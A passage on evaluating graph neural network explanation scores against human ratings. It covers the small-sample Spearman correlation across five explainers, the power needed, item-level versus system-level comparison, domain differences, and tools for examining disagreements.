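$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 18}{5\times 24}=0.1$$

Five explainers are too few to conclude that fidelity has almost nothing to do with human judgement. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 57 of those give a correlation of at least 0.1 with the fidelity ranking. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about −0.9 to 0.9, so the result is compatible with either strong agreement or strong disagreement.

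A near-tie can also change the result. If people rate A and E almost equally, a few more raters could put A third and E fourth, and the correlation would then be 0.5.

Rating more graphs doesn't make up for having only five explainers. In Dai and colleagues' system-level formula, each system contributes one average, however many texts it has summarised. Similarly, rating a thousand more graphs would make the five explainers' averages more precise but wouldn't add any new ones. By a standard approximation, researchers need about 20 explainers for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6.

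Versions of one explainer with different settings can help to reach that number, although they are less informative than separate methods. Dai and colleagues describe a summarisation study that included barely trained models to widen the range of quality. Including poor explainers would do the same for graphs, but very bad explanations are easy to distinguish with any sensible score, so researchers should report the correlation with and without the poor explainers.

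The alternative is to compute a correlation across explainers for each graph and average the results. This item-level comparison shows whether the score can be used to choose the better explanation of a particular prediction, while the system-level comparison shows whether it can be used to choose the better explainer. The item-level average can be precise with many graphs, but if it covers only five explainers, it is still weak evidence of how well the score would work for a sixth.

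The comparison also needs human judgements. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2022) reports that a score for necessity and sufficiency correlates highly with accuracy on annotated datasets, but nobody rated the explanations.

A score that agrees with human judgement in one field may not do so in another. Dai and colleagues cite work by Ramprasad and colleagues in which two types of score had correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human judgements of news summaries, but only −0.03 to 0.11 for biomedical texts. Researchers should therefore test a score separately on molecules, sentences and payment networks, and report each correlation instead of one pooled figure.

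Correlations also don't show why a score and people disagree. In *ExCritique*, a paper on written explanations of answers about images, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) point out that a low score can reflect a bad explanation or a mistake by the metric. They gave 16 researchers and practitioners an interactive tool that linked each score to the evidence behind it, and the participants identified more potential problems than they did with a spreadsheet-style display. A similar check for graphs could take the explanations on which a score and the raters differ most and examine each alongside the label rule, the human rationales and the model's replacement-test results.
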